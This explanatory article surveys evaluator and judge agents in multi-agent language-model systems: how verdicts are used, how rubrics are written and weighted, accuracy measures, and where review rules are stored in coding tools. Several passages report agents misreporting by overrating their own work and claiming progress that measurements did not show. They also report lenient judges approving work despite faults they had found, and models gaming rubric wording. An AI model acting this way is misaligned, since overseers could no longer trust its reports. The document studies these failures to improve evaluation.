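# Evaluator and critic agents in multi-agent language model systems: how they are given standards and how they are checked

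## What evaluator agents do and how their accuracy is described

An evaluator agent is a language model, or a small system built around one, that judges the output of another language model agent. Evaluators are used in software that divides a task among several agents. One agent writes the code, report or proof, and another compares it with a written standard and decides whether it is good enough. This resembles code review or copy-editing, except that the writer and the reviewer are both models, often copies of the same one.

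Nowicki and Bhat (2026) printed the log of one such exchange in *Outcomes*, a guide to the agent platform of the AI company Anthropic. They asked a writing agent for a one-page brief on the economics of public fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The brief had to cover seven topics and support its factual claims with word-for-word quotations from pages the agent had read. A second agent, the grader, had a list of what counted as sufficient coverage of each topic. It opened every cited page, searched for the quoted words, and rejected the first draft for two reasons. The draft discussed demand charges (fees that a utility bases on peak power draw) without giving a figure, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news site, although the list required the company's own filing with the US securities regulator. The writer added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a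 document on the regulator's website. The grader rejected this version too, because the document was an earnings press release filed as an exhibit and the list required an annual or quarterly report. The writer cited the annual report in its third version, which the grader passed. The exchange took just under thirteen minutes.

The writer here is the *worker*, the agent whose output another agent judges. Some publications call the worker a generator or an actor. The grader is the *evaluator*, the general term for any model or agent that judges a worker's output against a standard. A *judge* is an evaluator that reads the work and returns a score or verdict, often in a single model call. A *critic* mainly writes criticism for the worker to act on. A *verifier* checks whether a specific claim or result is correct, and can be an ordinary program with no language model, such as a test suite.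 One agent may do all of this. For example, the grader of the charging brief acted as a verifier when it searched a page for a quotation and as a critic when it explained what the draft lacked.

A *criterion* is one checkable requirement, for instance that a net loss figure comes from an annual or quarterly report. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights, thresholds or examples. The evaluator returns a *verdict*, which can be pass or fail, a score, or a request for revision.

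### What a verdict decides

In the charging example, the verdict decided whether the writer had to continue. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the same feature, "satisfied" ends the work, "needs revision" starts another round, and "failed" covers cases such as a rubric that does not apply to what the worker delivered. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a similar grader and contrasts it with the older practice of using judges to score an application's outputs offline and in batches.

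A verdict can also determine whether a task is treated as finished. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sets out a rule that an agent operating a graphical interface may never certify that its own work is complete. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots to confirm that the requested change is visible and was not already there, and that fields meant to stay the same still show their old values.

In *Gamma* (2026), a memory system for robotic manipulation, a verifier checks the statements that agents propose for a shared memory bank. It admits, corrects, rejects or defers each one. A deferred statement has no effect while it waits, and the verifier checks it again at every time step.

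Other verdicts are used to develop models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists three such uses: comparing models, supplying the reward in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs), and filtering synthetic training data. While a wrong verdict in a revision loop spoils one document, one in a reward or data filter can affect everything the trained model later writes.

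### Why a separate agent does the judging

Nowicki and Bhat object to giving the worker the rubric and letting it check itself, a design that would use fewer resources. They concede that the rubric helps the worker aim better, but argue that a worker that knows the criteria will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded, and will not reopen a page it has already cited.

Measurements mostly support the claim that agents overrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), coding agents rebuilt programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then estimated their own score, from 0 to 100, on tests they could not see. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average and gave high marks even to failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated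 itself, typically by more than ten points, so overrating was common but not universal, at least on this benchmark. Opus 5's low estimates were still a poor guide to quality, and it sometimes overrated itself too. It and Sol both guessed about 70 for their attempts at rebuilding the PHP language, which scored 7 and 14.5.

When an agent works in a long loop, errors in judging its own changes can accumulate. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Park and Choi ran a pilot of 54 cycles in which a simulation of users, hidden from the agent, measured the real effect of each change. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but the measured result stayed flat or fell in 56 percent of them. When the agent's claims decided which changes to keep, the loop accepted every change and lost 19 percent of the best result it had reached.

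Some of this bias comes from where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared how ten models rated an action presented by a user in a new conversation with how they rated the same action in their own earlier turn. In at least some settings, every model rated the action as safer or more correct when it looked like the model's own. The inflation was largest for incorrect code, where it does the most harm. In a new conversation, models rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed them in 99 percent of cases. This fell to 89 percent when the model rated a patch in the same turn in which it had written it. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself produce the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently fix it.

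That result helps explain why the grader in the charging example could be the same model as the writer, with the same tools. The grader differed in having a fresh context window (the text a model can see at one time), which held none of the writer's reasoning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives this as the purpose of separating the two. But a fresh window cannot supply knowledge that the model itself lacks.

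An evaluator may also act on evidence that the worker agents overlook. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. From the logs, the researchers estimate that a set of controls including independent judges would address most of these failures, but they did not rerun the tasks with a judge in place.

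Separating the evaluator from the worker does not by itself make the evaluator strict. An engineer at Anthropic who built worker-evaluator pairs for web design, and later for full-stack applications, reported in March 2026 that the evaluator still tended to be lenient towards model-written output. In early runs it found real faults and then justified approving the work anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and after several rounds its grading was reasonable. Adjusting a separate evaluator in this way was much easier than making the worker critical of its own output.

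Other tests also find that judges are usually lenient by default. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of incomplete tasks. This was every judge's most common error, although a smaller group, including GPT-5.2, leaned towards strictness overall. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a testing exercise on agent safety in several languages, found judge models more lenient than human evaluators. One judge recognised that an agent had begun a task but still recorded an outright refusal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a software package that a judge praised as idiomatic and rated 4 out of 5, while a human reviewer gave it 2. The judge had given more weight to clean naming and tidy comments than to what the code would do when it ran.

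Better instructions may not be enough to make an evaluator accurate. Park and Choi also tried a separate, strong judge that read the full text, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Regressions made up 44 percent of the cycles it accepted, and it rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. On another task, where the file itself showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge stopped mistaking stagnation for progress. They attribute the difference to the judge's access to the outcome, which careful reading could not replace.

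### From reading a text to inspecting the work

Before language models were used as evaluators, developers paid people to rate outputs or used formulas that measured how closely an output matched a reference answer. The formulas worked poorly for open-ended writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using large language models (LLMs) as judges instead. Early evaluators only read what they judged. In this study, GPT-4 read a question with one or two finished answers and returned a grade or a preference in a single call. It agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. It also made mistakes similar to those found in later work, such as accepting wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. Zheng and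 colleagues suspected that judges favoured their own answers, but had too little data to tell.

You et al. write this kind of judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the material supplied with it, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training. That may be enough to judge an essay. But an agent that books a flight can write a polished confirmation after the booking has failed, and only the booking system shows whether the booking succeeded.

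In October 2024, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues proposed in *Agent-as-a-Judge* that the evaluator itself be an agent that can inspect files and intermediate steps, and they tried the idea on 55 software development tasks. In a later definition of the term by You and colleagues, the evaluator begins in a state s₀ that contains the work. At each step t it takes an action aₜ, such as opening a file or querying a database, receives an observation oₜ, and updates its state. The verdict comes from the final state. At least one action must gather evidence, verify a particular point, or reconsider a judgement in light of another check, so asking the same judge five times and counting votes does not qualify.

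### Two error rates

Suppose workers produce 100 pieces of work, 70 of them correct, and an evaluator accepts 63 of the correct pieces and 9 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong work | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Suppose an evaluator accepts 63 of 70 correct pieces of work and 9 of 30 wrong ones. Its *true acceptance rate*, the share of correct work it accepts, is 63/70 = 0.9. Its *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong work it accepts, is 9/30 = 0.3. Statisticians call the true acceptance rate *sensitivity* and one minus the false acceptance rate (here 0.7) *specificity*.

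Both rates are necessary because a useless evaluator can still have high overall accuracy. The evaluator in the table is right 84 times out of 100. One that accepted everything would be right 70 times, or 90 times if 90 of the pieces were correct, without catching a single fault. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when 14 models judged feedback on students' Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was high because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. Given the 100 pieces in the table, such a judge would accept about 67 of the 70 correct ones and at least 22 of the 30 wrong ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

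The share of work that an evaluator accepts also differs from the share that is correct. If c is the share of correct work, then

share accepted = (true acceptance rate × c) + (false acceptance rate × (1 − c)).

In the table this gives 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72, which is close to the true 0.70 only by luck. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the same pair of error rates and show that the share of work accepted equals the share that is correct only at c = 0.75. If weaker workers got 30 pieces out of 100 right, the same evaluator would accept 48.

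Of those 48 accepted pieces, 21 would be wrong (44 percent), compared with 9 of 72 (12.5 percent) in the table. The evaluator is unchanged, but the work it receives is worse. The 44 percent that Park and Choi report for their strong judge is a figure of this kind, so it partly reflects how seldom the agent improved anything.

The 7 wrongly rejected pieces and the 9 wrongly accepted ones have different consequences. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that a false pass puts a broken agent into service, whereas a false fail leads only to a retry or a discarded sample. On this view, the false acceptance rate matters more than overall agreement. It matters even more when a system learns from the verdicts, because an optimiser can exploit errors that consistently lean one way, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is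 Not an Oracle* points out. But the argument assumes that retries are quick and do no damage. If each attempt takes hours, seven needless rejections waste a lot of time, and a worker that receives a mistaken complaint may break something that was working.

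## Writing criteria that a model can check

An evaluator needs a description of good work that it can compare with the worker's output. People's initial requests, such as "make it look good", rarely include one. The Anthropic engineer who had to correct lenient evaluators first met this problem in web design, and explained in March 2026 that a model's answers to "is this design beautiful?" tend to be inconsistent, but that it can compare a page with written principles of good design.

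The engineer wrote four criteria. Design quality meant that colours, typography, layout and images combined to give the page a distinct mood and identity. Originality required signs of deliberate choices, so a page failed if it used unmodified stock components or the purple gradients over white cards typical of AI-made sites. Craft covered technical matters such as spacing and contrast, and functionality covered whether users could find the main actions without guessing.

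Claude already did well on craft and functionality but tended to produce bland pages, so the engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality. Those weights suited the task of improving Claude's work, but someone choosing between finished sites might reasonably put usability first.

Whether a page has a "distinct mood" is still a matter of taste. The engineer conveyed their own taste to the evaluator through examples with detailed score breakdowns, which also reduced drift in its scoring from round to round. The worker then built a page, the evaluator scored it and wrote a critique, and the two repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose before levelling off. But the engineer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, so the criteria only partly matched the engineer's taste.

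Both agents had the criteria from the start, and the criteria influenced the worker directly. Its first page, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, was already noticeably better than one made without any such prompt. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" also had the less welcome effect of pushing pages towards one particular look, though it seems to describe quality rather than style.

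### Choices in designing a rubric

An engineer writing any rubric has to decide whether to score on a scale, how much to put in one criterion, and how to combine the results. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) turns many such decisions into settings in an open-source program, so developers can compare the options on their own tasks.

Judges tend to agree with people more often on yes/no answers than on graded ones. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared three judge models with nine human experts who marked long research reports. It measured agreement with macro F1, which averages how well the judge's labels match the experts' for each label and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the only labels were "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was also allowed. Part of the gap arises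 because three labels leave more room for disagreement than two.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly only 38 to 58 percent of the time, but was within one step 85 to 93 percent of the time. With only one yes/no criterion, the difference may come as much from what was being judged as from the format. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three grading scales and found that models and people agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5 in most cases.

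Yes/no answers don't show when a page has improved but still fails, such as when it goes from ugly to dull. The web-design worker needed to know about such improvements because it was told to refine a design while the scores were rising and to try another direction when they were not.

Combining several requirements in one criterion can make scores inconsistent and hard to act on. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of awarding ten points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". One grader may give a dull but accurate summary eight points and another may give it four, and the worker can't tell from either score what to fix. Splitting the criterion solves this, but some qualities depend on how the parts work together. Anthropic's design-quality criterion, for example,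 covered whether the parts of a page formed a whole, which separate checks on colour and typography would have missed.

A judge can assess separate criteria all in one call or make a call for each. Autorubric makes separate calls so that a good impression on one criterion does not influence the next. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested grouping criteria in one call with six models. For research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), grouping changed accuracy only slightly, and not always for the worse. For logs of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten percentage points. Separate calls require more computation, because the judge has to process the same log again for every criterion. They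 also prevent the judge from noticing that two criteria conflict.

The results on individual criteria are useful as feedback. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews against ten yes/no criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the model scored 0.47. They then gave the failed criteria to a second model, which rewrote the instruction once. The score rose to 0.85, about level with the 0.82 from an expert's instructions. With a different grader, the score rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored higher, at 0.78.

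#### Weights and thresholds

When criteria have weights, a common way to combine them is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. A negative weight belongs to a fault, such as a factual error, and lowers the score when the fault is present. Autorubric keeps the result between 0 and 1. Sharma and colleagues use the same formula with weights from −5 to 5, and treat criteria weighted 4 or 5 in either direction as mandatory.

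When a rubric adds up weighted scores, an output can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. Aich and colleagues describe a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. It gives five points for the correct filename, five for reporting an error figure, five for clear headings and one for making the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15/16, or 94 percent. A better version gives five points for the recommendation and its reason, three for the error figure and one for the filename, so a memo with the wrong recommendation scores at most 4/9, or 44 percent.

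They also looked for this fault in 60 rubrics that people had written for two agent benchmarks. On average, a response that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would keep 95 percent of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a ranking was possible, less essential criteria tended to carry more points. But GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles, decided which criteria were essential. The results therefore show that the model's judgments differed from those of the rubric writers, who may sometimes have been right.

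A hard threshold prevents this kind of compensation. When the Anthropic engineer moved on to full applications, each criterion had a minimum score, and work that fell below any of them failed that stage of the build. But with many criteria, even an evaluator that rarely makes mistakes can often reject good work. The engineer's agents agreed on 27 criteria for one level editor. If the evaluator correctly accepts each satisfied criterion 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, work that meets all 27 passes only 0.98²⁷ ≈ 58 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also mentions hybrid scoring. One version would require a few essential criteria and add up points for the rest.

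It may be safer to have an ordinary program apply the thresholds. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge whose rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

#### Examples and missing evidence

Worked examples help some judges. On student answers to chemistry questions, Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini-3-Flash five marked answers, balanced between passes and fails so that the judge would not infer how often answers usually pass. Its accuracy over 819 decisions rose from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, with 54 decisions corrected and 32 new mistakes. On the chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, made almost no difference for Gemini, and raised it by 2.1 points for the much weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B.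 Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setting only once, so differences of this size may be chance, but none of the settings they tried helped every judge. Sharma and colleagues put short examples inside the criteria themselves, such as the name of a relevant study, and agreement with people rose by one to four points.

Autorubric also allows the answer "cannot assess" when the work lacks the evidence needed to judge a criterion. The developer chooses whether to skip the criterion, give it no points, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Skipping is fair when the criterion does not apply, but it removes the criterion's weight from the denominator of the score, so a worker that leaves out unfavorable evidence can score higher than one that supplies it and fails.

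### A financial rubric, line by line

Anthropic recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" in place of "The data looks good". Its documentation includes a longer example, a rubric for a spreadsheet in which the worker has to build a discounted cash flow model of the retailer Costco. Such a model estimates a company's value from the cash it is expected to generate. The discount rate converts future cash into today's money, and the terminal value is the value of the cash from all the years after the detailed projection ends. The rubric has twelve lines and is shortened here.

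| The model… | Can an evaluator check this from the file alone? |
|---|---|
| uses revenue from the last 5 fiscal years | Only that five years are there; the figures need the company's accounts |
| projects revenue at least 5 years ahead | Yes |
| states its growth assumptions, which are reasonable | "Stated", yes; "reasonable" is a judgment |
| separates cost of goods from operating expenses | Yes |
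| keeps margins consistent with past trends, or justifies deviations | No, "consistent" and "justifies" are judgments |
| calculates the discount rate from stated costs of equity and debt | Yes |
| gives a source or justification for three market inputs | Only that one is there; whether it is adequate is a judgment |
| states which of two methods gives the terminal value | Yes |
| keeps terminal growth within long-term GDP growth | No, the rubric gives no GDP figure |
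| is one .xlsx file with clearly labelled sheets | Yes, more or less |
| has key assumptions on their own sheet | Yes, more or less |
| tests sensitivity to the discount rate and terminal growth | Yes |

An evaluator can check seven of the twelve lines with little beyond the file. The line on GDP growth would be easy to check if it named a country and a forecast. Some lines also conflict. The rubric lets the worker base the terminal value on an exit multiple, meaning a sale price expressed as a multiple of earnings. A financial model built that way needs no terminal growth rate, but two other lines assume it has one, so an evaluator that applies each line strictly would reject a method the rubric allows.

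"Reasonable" is the hardest word to replace. One way to rewrite the growth line is to divide it into three criteria:

1. The assumptions sheet gives a revenue growth rate for every projected year.
2. Each rate lies between the lowest and highest annual growth in the historical data, or has a note that names a specific cause and a source.
3. The source in each note supports the stated cause.

Suppose past revenue growth was 5, 6, 8 and 9 percent. A projection of 7 percent passes the second criterion, while one of 14 percent needs a note to justify it, perhaps citing planned store openings in the annual report. The evaluator can check the first two criteria using only the file, but it has to open the source to check the third.

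The new version is easier to apply consistently, but it measures something slightly different. Growth of 9 percent in every projected year would pass without a note, even though an analyst might find it implausible. One unusual past year would also widen the accepted range for every projected year. If that matters, the author could keep a fourth criterion on overall plausibility and attach examples of forecasts that an analyst accepted and rejected.

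### What makes a criterion uncheckable

Anthropic suggests checking a task by asking whether two experts working independently would reach the same pass or fail verdict. The same test works for a criterion. Aich and colleagues used experts' critiques of 85 rubrics to identify nine types of rubric failure.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
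| Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, with no list of correct totals |
| Several requirements in one | One mark for clarity, accuracy and engagement together |
| Missing criterion | The task sets a length for an email, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Too rigid | Code must use one particular library when the task allows any |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
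| Hackable | Points for ten advantages and ten drawbacks, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must cite five academic works |
| Wrong weights | The filename counts for more than the recommendation |

The first three faults make verdicts inconsistent. The others can be worse, because graders may all agree on a wrong verdict, which hides the error. Adding detail to a vague criterion can replace one fault with another. For example, changing the subjective "thorough" to "at least ten points" creates a criterion that a response can meet without being thorough.

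Ungrounded criteria occur even in carefully made rubrics. Before building RuVerBench, their benchmark for judges, Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria that people had written and checked for existing benchmarks. They removed about 6 percent of source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable. One of these required a report to use the "most up-to-date" information without naming a source or a date. An evaluator that searches in December may reject a report that was current in June. Peng and colleagues would keep such a criterion if the task fixed the date. They also removed criteria that depended on personal preference, combined several independent conditions, or duplicated others. Rubrics that nobody has reviewed probably contain more of these faults.

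Vague criteria can lead a judge to accept false answers. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. It may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window, although the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. To catch the error, the judge needs the return policy and a criterion that compares the stated period with it. The paper's checks for a criterion include whether it covers a single behaviour, whether the judge can see the evidence it needs, and whether its scope has clear limits.

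Roy and colleagues also tested how easily a model could write answers that scored well on a criterion while violating its purpose. They revised the wording of the criteria, for example by stating when a criterion applies, listing behaviour that should earn no credit, or capping the score when something essential is missing. The revisions were a partial defence, reducing the share of these attempts that succeeded from 46.4 to 36.0 percent with little loss of agreement between judges.

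Wording may also affect verdicts in less obvious ways. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier trained on the rubric text alone, without the answer being judged, predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of that accuracy is expected because some requirements are harder to meet than others. The result does not establish that the wording caused the verdicts, but it is a reason to rephrase a criterion and see whether the verdict changes.

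#### Measuring a rubric before using it

A developer can look for faults before any worker sees the rubric. One of the measures that Aich and colleagues borrowed from educational testing is the content validity ratio. If nₑ of N panel members consider a criterion essential, the ratio is

(nₑ − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to 1, when everyone does. Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics to see how such measures respond. The ratio fell sharply when they replaced real requirements with keywords or word counts. Another measure, the average relevance of the criteria to the task, rose when they merged criteria, because each merged criterion covered more of the task. Tuning a rubric to raise that average would therefore produce long criteria that are hard to score.

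A simple classifier that used 17 of these measures identified which of eight faults had been introduced in 75.0 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubric and the task, was right 56.7 percent of the time. It labelled only 18 percent of the sound rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. The comparison favours the classifier, which was given the change in each measure from the undamaged version, something a developer with a new rubric doesn't have. Still, the model's false alarms suggest that asking it "what is wrong with this rubric?" is a poor final check.

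### Who should write the rubric

In the most direct comparison of human-written and model-written rubrics, Zhang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges used no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or a rubric written by people who had seen only the task. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
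|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Human rubrics added 22 to 28 points for all seven judges, which were much better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. Generating more rubrics, or asking a model to refine its own, did not close the gap. The gap may be smaller on ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was easy to misjudge. Newer models may also write better criteria.

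One task asked for code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and to define a smaller set of supported queries. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and support for all cases, so the judge accepted a partial converter that claimed to be complete and rejected the honest answer. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. Some of these extra criteria may have been valid requirements that the human authors left out.

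A model-written rubric helped all seven judges in this test, but according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a poor one can do more harm than having no rubric. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase criteria written by experts, agreement between judges and people fell by 19 to 22 points on yes/no grading. A rubric generated by one model may also not suit another judge, because *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models apply their own criteria consistently but differ from one another.

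Rubrics written by people take a lot of work. In ResearchRubrics, one person drafted the task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both agreed, and a third made a final check. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours to build, or roughly an hour per criterion. People also make the errors that Peng and colleagues found in their audit, and they may revise their criteria once they start grading.

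A compromise that takes less effort is to start from an example known to be good. Anthropic suggests giving Claude the example, asking what makes it good, and turning the analysis into a rubric. It says this often works better than writing criteria without an example, but gives no measurements. Related experiments support the idea. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a model given expert rubrics from similar tasks writes criteria that resemble expert ones more closely than those it writes unaided. Roy and colleagues extracted criteria from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Some criteria, such as length, often distinguished the two answers but did not predict which one people preferred. After they dropped these criteria, judges chose the preferred answer 68.6 percent of the time, up from 65.0 percent.

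Accidental features of an example can become requirements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used a model to write rubrics for scientific prose. Under the first rubrics, expert human writing averaged 3.4 and the model's own writing averaged 7.6. A second model then repeatedly revised the instructions for producing the rubrics, using cases where the rubrics had ranked the model's text above the expert's. The averages changed to 5.0 for the experts and 2.7 for the model, but the new rubrics also rewarded sections that read like self-contained miniature papers.

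A good example can also test a finished rubric. Anthropic advises developers to keep a reference solution that should pass every check. If the evaluator rejects it, the rubric or the evaluator needs correcting. This test can expose requirements that the worker could not have known. For example, an audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench found that a task could require a script with no instructions on where to save it, even though the tests checked for the file in one particular place.

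## Where the criteria are kept and which agents read them

The simplest place to keep a criterion is the evaluator's own prompt. The Anthropic engineer put the corrections for the lenient full-stack evaluator there, so only that evaluator received them, and changing them meant editing the prompt before the next run. This approach is quick, but every other project that uses the same standard needs its own copy.

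A developer can avoid the copying by storing the rubric as a file. The Anthropic platform that graded the charging brief accepts a rubric either as text in the request that starts the work or as a file that the developer uploads once and names in later requests. A firm that orders a valuation model every week could use the same file to grade each one. The rubric does not override the task description, and if the two contradict each other, the grader can return "failed", which ends the work. The grader also reports to the worker which criteria its output met and which it missed, so after one round the worker has much of the rubric even if it never received the text.

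A reused rubric may fit a task less closely than one written for that task. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model divided its tasks into subtasks and scored its own attempts at them. It succeeded 72.3 percent of the time with a new rubric for each subtask and 67.8 percent with one general rubric for all of them. The scores served as rewards in training, so the gap may be different for an evaluator that only grades finished work. The gap would probably be smaller for similar tasks, such as weekly valuations.

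### Two files in Claude Code Review

Coding tools often take their criteria from text files in the repository, the shared store of a project's code and history. A developer or agent proposes changes to the code by opening a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main version. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several Claude agents review each pull request. Two files guide these reviews, and they differ in which agents read them and how much weight the agents give them.

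`CLAUDE.md` contains instructions for all work on the project, such as build commands and naming conventions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads it at the start of every session, and the reviewers read it as background. A `CLAUDE.md` file in a subfolder applies only to the code in that folder. When a pull request newly breaks one of these rules, the reviewers report a "nit", a minor problem worth fixing that should not delay the merge. They also report when a change makes a statement in the file outdated.

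`REVIEW.md` is meant only for the reviewers. The service pastes it word for word into every review agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task), where it has the highest priority, above Anthropic's default guidance. Coding sessions do not load it automatically, but an agent that can read the repository can open it.

By default, the reviewers look for bugs that would break software in use, and label the serious ones "Important". A `REVIEW.md` file can change what they look for and how they rate its severity. Anthropic's example, for the server side of an application, reserves "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent the team from undoing a release. It limits each review to five nits and excludes automatically generated files. It also adds checks for every pull request, such as whether log entries contain email addresses.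 Other `REVIEW.md` files might require the reviewers to cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does, or to report only serious problems after the first review.

Suppose `CLAUDE.md` requires a test for every new API route (an address at which other programs can call a service), and an agent adds a route without one. The reviewers would normally report this as a nit, but they would report it as Important if `REVIEW.md` contained the line "treat any violation of `CLAUDE.md` as Important". The review service never blocks a merge itself, but a team can write a script that reads the number of Important findings and blocks the merge if there are any, so the line in `REVIEW.md` can affect whether the code is merged.

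Because `REVIEW.md` is pasted word for word, if it tells the reviewers to follow the rules in `docs/security.md`, they receive that sentence but not the rules. A team therefore has to copy the rules into `REVIEW.md`, but not too many, because Anthropic warns that a long file weakens the rules that matter most.

Developers can also review a change locally with `/code-review`, which follows `CLAUDE.md` but ignores `REVIEW.md`. A change can therefore pass the local review and still break a rule that only the pull request reviewers are given.

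### How Codex and other tools take their rules

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes its review rules from `AGENTS.md`, a file that also guides its coding. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a team adds a "Review guidelines" section to the file, and Codex applies the guidance in the `AGENTS.md` nearest to each changed file. On GitHub, Codex reports only problems in its two highest priority classes, P0 and P1, so a team that wants it to report typos in documentation has to add a rule such as "Treat typos in docs as P1." A user can request a special check of one pull request in a comment, such as "@codex review for security regressions".

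Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, uses an example from Codex's own repository to explain why the rules belong next to the code. Another OpenAI product listens for a group of internal notifications, so a rule in the repository protects them even though the code marks them as experimental. If an agent tidying up the code changed the ending of one notification's name from "completed" to "done", the program would still compile, but the other product would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer who saw only the changed line would not know that the other product depends on the name.

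OpenAI tested its reviewer on changes that broke known rules and on similar changes that were harmless. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98 percent of the required findings, compared with 58.3 percent for the baseline. Many of these findings would be hard to guess without the rules, so the result mainly shows that Codex uses the rules it receives. Srikanth does not give a false-alarm rate, but reports that broad instructions easily produced unhelpful comments and that small sets of rules for particular parts of the code worked better.

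In GitHub Copilot, coding agents and reviewers read the same instruction files by default. GitHub (2025) added a setting, `excludeAgent`, that hides a file from one or the other, so the reviewer can also have separate rules.

| | Claude Code Review | Codex | Copilot code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules shared with coding agents | `CLAUDE.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` and files ending in `.instructions.md` |
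| Rules for reviewers only | `REVIEW.md` | No separate file | An instruction file hidden from the coding agent |
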